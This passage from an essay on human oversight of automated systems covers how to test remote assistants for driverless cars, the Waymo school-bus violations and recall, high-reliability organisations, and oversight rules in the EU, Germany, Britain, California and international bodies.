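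For the school bus, supporting the claim about the software requires 60,000 encounters with loading buses and no unprompted mistake. Supporting the claim about the assistants requires 1,200 scenes with active signals and no miss, which a company could readily collect. The software claim probably requires simulation as well as driving, and the company then has to argue in its safety case that the simulated buses resemble real ones.

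The cases must also be independent and typical of service, and somebody must notice every failure. Ten thousand frames of one bus are much closer to one case than to 10,000. After a software update, the count starts again unless the company can show that the update didn't affect the function in question.

### Testing people and machine together

The most direct evidence comes from testing people and machine together, as the PRAIM and MASAI studies did for breast screening. The test should use the staff who will do the work, including the best and the weakest, because prompts affected skilled and less skilled readers in opposite ways. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, paid online participants benefited less from AI than other people did, so recruiting them instead of trained assistants could give a misleading answer.

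The workload has to be realistic as well, so the company should test both ordinary hours and a surge like the one during the San Francisco blackout. Testers should also send each reply to a simulated car and count the unsafe movements that result.

Testers have to plant rare cases in the test because waiting for them to occur takes too long. If the machine fails in 1% of cases, collecting 100 failures takes about 10,000 cases, and even 100 failures would give an estimate of the person's miss rate only to within about 10 percentage points. The planted cases should include some in which the machine is confident and wrong. But planting too many can change how people answer, as adding extra cancers to a radiologist's list can, and Alberdi and colleagues suspect that the share of software failures people expect also changes their answers.

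A company that handles many requests can avoid most of this problem by hiding recorded scenes in the ordinary queue and not sending the replies to any car. In the earlier staffing example, assistants handled 1,500 requests an hour. If one request in 1,000 were a recorded scene of a bus with active signals, the assistants would together see 36 a day and get through the 1,200 scenes in about five weeks. The extra work would be negligible, and the assistants would have little reason to expect the next recorded scene.

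The results then need reweighting by how often each kind of scene occurs in service, as in the calculation by Strigini and colleagues. Planted scenes can represent only the kinds of failure somebody has thought of or recorded, so the company should add every new incident and near miss to the collection.

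## What the operating organisation must do, and what the law requires

Recording incidents makes a service safer only if the operating organisation changes something in response. This process is the outer loop. It is too slow to help a car that is waiting behind a bus now, but without it cars across the fleet will keep sending the same requests for help or making the same mistakes.

### The outer loop, step by step

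For a taxi company whose cars have trouble with school buses, the loop would run as follows:

1. Log each doubtful case, with the software's estimate before it asked, the images the assistant saw, the reply, the times and what the car then did.
2. Establish the true answer, for example from video recorded a few seconds later, and look for patterns such as low sun or one make of bus.
3. Collect more examples of the pattern, including some from places the log doesn't cover.
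4. Retrain the software or change its rules. If the pattern lies in the human answers, reword the question or retrain the staff.
5. Verify the changed system on old cases as well as new ones.
6. Release it to a few vehicles, then to the rest.
7. Check in service that the failures have stopped.

The log in step 1 misses cases where the car wrongly classifies the lights as off with high confidence, because the car then sends no question. The company therefore needs other sources, such as police citations, complaints, and a random sample of encounters in which the car sent no question.

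Human answers also need checking before they become training data. In the earlier example, where the software estimated a 90% chance of active signals, 18 of the 116 "No" replies were wrong. A developer who used those wrong replies as labels would train the software to ignore active signals.

### The school-bus violations in Austin

Waymo cars have illegally passed school buses. The case tests every step of this loop and has an unusually full public record. The timeline below draws mainly on Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Information on the later violations comes from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the NTSB and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

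| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do, and most cars have it by mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report of a car passing a bus in Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
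| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Cars pass school buses in Austin again |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more violations, the first after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 25 March | Another car passes a bus while children are boarding |
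| 9 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

The defect involved a feature that keeps Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Some cars recognised a loading bus and stopped correctly, but their software then classified them as being in its way, and they drove on. The feature was old and had caused no known trouble of this kind until a new prediction method changed when the feature took effect. Engineers who retested only the prediction software could easily have missed this, so step 5 has to include old cases that nobody expects the change to affect.

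Waymo's monitoring recorded the September event, but the company recognised it only later as the first of a series. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. The school district found its cases separately, when it checked its bus-camera footage. It did so only after the Atlanta incident, and its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. NHTSA had reasoned in October that earlier similar incidents were likely, since the cars were covering about two million miles a week. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras. Cities without them may have had violations that nobody recorded.

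The diagnosis also looks incomplete. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in a late-November letter (Austin ISD, 2025). The gap doesn't prove that there was a second cause, because a violation need not lead to a citation and the periods differ a little. But the January exchange with the remote assistant does show a second cause, because changing how the software treats priority vehicles could not have corrected a person's wrong "No".

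### Checking whether the fix worked

In its letter, the district counted five violations after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the release took until 17 November. By mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

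That makes five more violations in roughly five weeks of school. At the earlier average of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected seven or eight. Even if the rate had not changed, five or fewer would occur by chance about one time in four, so these counts are weak evidence of improvement. Waymo spoke of "material improvement" and may have had better evidence, since it knows how many buses its cars met.

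At 1.5 violations a week, there is only a 5% chance of two weeks without one. Two clean weeks would therefore have been fair evidence that the fix had helped, and the company could have waited for them before telling anyone it had solved the problem. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that would take about 20 clean weeks, by the rule of three from the previous section.

Waymo may have reached that point since then. The Straits Times reports that Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026, a period that included about 20 weeks of school by 9 November. If the cameras and the police work as they did in 2025, this is good evidence that violations in Austin have become much rarer.

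NHTSA is less satisfied and has opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency says most of the incidents came after the fix was complete. This is hard to square with the published Austin counts, which show 19 violations before the end of November and only a handful afterwards. Presumably NHTSA has reports from other cities or has left out some of the early cases.

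The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause. It added the March violation to its investigation, which it expects to take 12 to 14 months, and that would mean a final report in early 2027. NHTSA can demand documents, fine a company that withholds them and press for a recall, while the NTSB can only make recommendations. Koopman notes that the NTSB has rated NHTSA's own responses to several past recommendations unacceptable.

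Waymo and the district also held a joint session with seven buses to collect more data on different light patterns, but violations continued.

### Limiting the service during a repair

In November 2025 the district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children travel to and from school. An NHTSA official later asked the company whether it had done so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined the district's request. It said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

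Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters safely each week, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. But Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. The right comparison is violations per stopped bus encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but the public doesn't have that figure.

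The district also says that about 98% of the drivers it cites don't offend again. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is unfair, because a fleet meets many more buses than one driver does. However, Waymo can correct every car at once, whereas a citation corrects only one driver.

Waymo has been willing to limit its service in other cases. When it emerged that its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while engineers worked on a remedy (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving when its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to another NHTSA recall notice. These restrictions narrow the operating domain until the software can handle the excluded conditions, which is the same kind of limit the district had requested.

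One difference is that Waymo had no finished remedy in those two cases, whereas it believed it had already fixed the school-bus problem. That belief was a reasonable ground for refusing in late November, but a poor one by mid-January, because the violations had continued. Waymo could also have taken milder measures. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses.

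A company should settle this question before it has a commercial reason to prefer one answer. It could commit in advance to removing a situation from the operating domain after, say, two violations of the same kind following a fix, and to restoring it only after a set number of weeks without a violation. Koopman would go further and have states give automated vehicles penalty points, as they do human drivers, with an enforced stop when a vehicle accumulates too many.

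### People and AI as a high-reliability organisation

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident, that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers responded by studying organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. They called these high-reliability organisations and identified five attributes they share.

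Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies this research to AI. He argues that because a human organisation deploys every AI system, the people and the software must reach high reliability together. The table lists each attribute and suggests one duty that would follow from it for a taxi company. The duties do not come from Dietterich.

| Attribute | Practice in high-reliability organisations | A duty for a taxi company |
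|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff study near misses and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough | Report every illegal or aborted manoeuvre, even without a crash, and search the fleet's records for others like it |
| Reluctance to simplify | People with different training propose competing explanations | Have a team that didn't write the fix look for other causes |
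| Sensitivity to operations | A small group always knows what the system is doing and why | Keep a desk that watches requests for help, road closures and emergency calls together |
| Commitment to resilience | Teams practise handling surprises | Rehearse a blackout or a bad software release with whoever is on shift |
| Under-specification of structures | Decisions go to whoever has the expertise, and anyone can halt operations | Let any remote assistant suspend new trips in an area, without penalty |

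The first duty is meant for near misses like the one on 22 September 2025, when the car slowed to 5 mph but hit nothing and received no citation. A search that day for other cars that had stopped for a bus and then moved off might have found the defect before the citations began on 25 September, but there were so few events that it might also have found nothing.

The last duty needs adapting because halting everything is safe in some workplaces but not on a public road. If an assistant could stop 800 taxis where they stood, the result might resemble the San Francisco blackout. Suspending new trips is much safer, and during that blackout it could have happened almost an hour earlier. The assistants were well placed to notice the flood of requests first, because they received it.

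Dietterich also wants the software itself to follow these principles. It should monitor its own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies. It should also model its own expertise and people's, so that it can send each problem to the right person. Learning to defer is one way to do this. More controversially, he proposes that software should look for overconfidence, complacency and hubris in the staff, and be able to halt operations when it finds them. Detecting inattention with a camera is feasible, but it is much more doubtful that software could identify hubris, and a false alarm would stop the service.

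Dietterich's argument also implies that some systems shouldn't be used at all. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events. It led them to 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. He can imagine such an organisation becoming reliable, with staff checking every alarm, but not when the face recognition is in an American officer's body camera, because an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check a match.

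### The objection that such organisations are costly and rare

Few organisations have all five attributes, and the classic examples have advantages that a taxi company lacks. Aircraft carriers don't compete for customers, and nuclear plants change their equipment slowly, whereas driverless cars may get new software many times a year. The research also can't show that the attributes caused the organisations' good records. Researchers chose organisations that had good records and then looked for what they had in common, but careless organisations might share some of the same attributes.

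The duties vary widely in cost. Keeping a three-person desk open around the clock takes about 15 employees on 35-hour weeks. By the same calculation, keeping 70 remote assistants on duty takes about 340, so the desk would add less than 5% to that staff. Near-miss reports and unannounced rehearsals cost even less. For a large operator, the expensive duties are probably suspending service and delaying software releases, because both reduce revenue.

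A small clinic with one automated eye-screening device could never employ such a team, so it would need the manufacturer or a regional screening programme to collect reports of near misses from many clinics and look for patterns.

Dietterich answers the objection by saying that an organisation that can't achieve high reliability shouldn't deploy AI in a high-risk task. He is closer to Perrow here than the history suggests, since both conclude that some systems are too dangerous to run. But this rule would prevent very few deployments unless someone outside the organisation can judge whether the organisation meets the standard, and that is partly a matter for the law.

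### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains the broadest legal requirement for human oversight. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and obliges their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
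- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A 2026 amendment softened the Act's general rule on teaching staff about AI but left this duty in place, as Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains.

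The Act requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they check every output, so its terms don't forbid software from clearing mammograms that no radiologist reads. The Act mostly doesn't apply directly to driverless cars, trains and aircraft, because the EU regulates them through separate laws. The Commission only has to take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The amendment moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, into a similar position.

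None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed.

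A system in use before the date that applies to it falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This creates an incentive to leave systems unchanged. A screening company that keeps its 2027 model could avoid the new duties, while one that redesigns its model in response to missed cancers might become subject to them. Whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change therefore matters a great deal to the outer loop.

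### Germany and Britain

Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" for vehicles that drive without anyone at the controls. The act doesn't require this person to watch continuously, so they aren't a supervisor in the sense used here. The technical supervisor must be able to switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle suggests. They must also assess the vehicle's reports on its own condition and contact the passengers if it enters a minimal risk condition. A 2022 ordinance also requires them to have technical qualifications and a driving licence.

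The German act divides work between the vehicle and the technical supervisor more precisely than most laws do. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop, suggest a manoeuvre and send the data the supervisor needs to judge it. It must also refuse an instruction that would endanger people. In the Austin case, the assistant answered a factual question without necessarily knowing what the vehicle would do next. Under the German act, the vehicle would have asked for approval to drive past the bus, so the consequence of saying yes would have been clear.

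The UK's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and puts responsibility on companies more than on individuals. A vehicle that can travel with no responsible person on board needs a licensed operator, whose job includes detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. Regulations under the Act are to set out most of the details, such as how many people the operator needs for this work. In 2025 the government aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

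The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. This could be more useful than a staffing rule, because a regulator who can obtain the rate of requests and the assistants' error rate could work out how many people a particular service needs.

### California and the US federal government

California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required a communication link that let a remote operator learn the vehicle's position and condition and talk to its passengers. The company also had to monitor the vehicle and the link continuously. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, added duties from July 2026. Companies must keep a telephone line open for the emergency services and fit their vehicles with a voice link, so that a firefighter beside the car can speak to a person working remotely. When officials declare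 an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

These duties address the trouble San Francisco's dispatchers had reaching Waymo during the blackout. The same law lets police send a company a notice of a traffic violation when there is no driver to cite. A separate California law on the location and licensing of remote drivers takes effect in July 2028.

When Senator Markey published his findings in March 2026, no federal safety standard set requirements for remote assistants. NHTSA instead acts after something has gone wrong. In a December 2025 letter, it asked Waymo about much of what a standard might cover, including what role remote assistance plays at a stopped school bus, under what criteria the car or the assistant can decide to proceed, how Waymo changes the assistants' screens, and which internal processes can ground the fleet. It also asked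 for the times of requests for help and video of the assistants' involvement. A company that can't answer such questions quickly probably isn't keeping the log that the outer loop needs.

According to a survey cited by the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, drivers in the United States illegally pass school buses about 39.3 million times in a year, and nearly all of those drivers are presumably human. That many violations is a reason to welcome automation that obeys the rule, but it doesn't excuse violations by automated vehicles.

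### International rules for cars, aircraft and ships

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, is one of the few rules that set specific times. It covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. The car must check that the driver is available, using signs such as eye blinks, head movements and use of the controls, and must treat the driver as unavailable if it hasn't confirmed at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds. After asking the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds for a response before it starts a stopping manoeuvre.

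A broader planned UN regulation would also cover vehicles with no driver. It relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and in-service monitoring and reporting. These requirements would make parts of the outer loop a legal duty. The UN scheduled the vote for June 2026.

The European aviation regulator EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they leave to people. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, who keeps full authority. At Level 2, a person and the AI work as a team, and in the closer form of teamwork the person has only partial authority. Level 3 covers advanced automation, which a person either oversees and can override when alerted, or doesn't oversee at all. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives detailed guidance for Levels 1 and 2 only, so it offers little for the fully automated case. But it deals with uncertain outputs more directly than the road rules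 do. It calls for monitoring the operating domain and the confidence of outputs, and for training people to respond when a monitor raises an alarm.

The International Maritime Organization has drafted a code for autonomous ships. It requires every ship to have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene, though the master need not be on board. One master may be responsible for several ships under certain conditions. The organisation planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force on 1 January 2032. A ship in open water can usually wait longer for a human response than a car can, so sharing a master is easier to defend at sea, unless several ships need the master at once, as they might in a storm.

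The table compares what these rules provide on three points that matter for an uncertain output.

| Rule | Uncertain outputs | Number of people | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to notice anomalies and override outputs | Two to verify a match in remote biometric identification, otherwise none stated | None stated |
| German act of 2021 | The vehicle must detect its own limits and stop | No ratio | Some duties "without delay", and the vehicle must give enough notice |
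| UK act of 2024 | Left to later rules | Left to operator licensing | Left to later rules where nobody on board is responsible |
| California's 2024 law | Not addressed | No ratio | Two minutes to redirect cars |
| UN Regulation 157 | The car must detect its limits and call the driver | One driver per car | Normally at least 10 seconds |
| EASA concept paper | Monitoring of output confidence | None stated | None stated |
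| Draft shipping code | General requirements for fallback | One master, possibly shared | No fixed time |

None of them sets a maximum error rate for the people in the loop. This is a serious gap because so much depended on the person's miss rate in the earlier examples. A staffing rule could require each company to show that it answers a set share of urgent requests in time, including during a surge, rather than fix a ratio of staff to vehicles.

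### Does requiring human oversight improve safety?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that many such requirements do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used in government decisions. He argues that people can't do what these policies expect, because they are bad at judging the quality of a program's advice and tend either to defer to it or to override it in the wrong cases. Worse, he says, having a person involved makes a faulty program look acceptable, so the agency can adopt it. When the program fails, people blame the front-line employee rather than whoever bought or built it.

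Green wants to put the burden of proof on the agency, which would first have to justify using the program at all and show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Green doesn't conclude that people should leave the decision to machines.

The experiments with mammogram readers and the Tempe crash support his view of human performance. His criticism that oversight gives false assurance applies especially well to Uber's programme, because its engineers relied on an alert person when they limited the automatic braking.

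Defenders of oversight reply that these are failures of badly designed jobs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) says that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that suit the role. The Tempe supervisor had the power to brake but was not paying attention. The assistant in Michigan had power over the decision but perhaps lacked a clear view of the facts. Oversight has worked when its designers gave people a task they could do. In the MASAI trial, for example, radiologists kept false alarms down by overruling many of the program's warnings.

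Oversight of driverless cars is also much easier to test than oversight of the government programs Green discusses, so a legal duty to provide it can be based on evidence. Those programs often predict things like whether a defendant will reoffend, where people disagree about what counts as a good decision and the outcome may stay unknown for years. With driverless cars, a question such as whether a school bus's stop arm is out has a correct answer, which the company can usually find on video within seconds.

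The two sides disagree more about what to do when human oversight is untested than about what works. A defender of Article 14 would say that an untested person with a stop button is better than nobody. Green would answer that the system may have been approved because it had the button, in which case the fair comparison is with not using the system. His answer is stronger for a new service than for an existing one, because removing the people from an existing service would leave the same system running with one fewer check.

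For remote assistance, a regulator could apply Green's test without a new kind of law. Before granting a permit, it could ask for the share of planted school-bus scenes the assistants answered correctly and the longest time a car waited for an answer during a rehearsed blackout.
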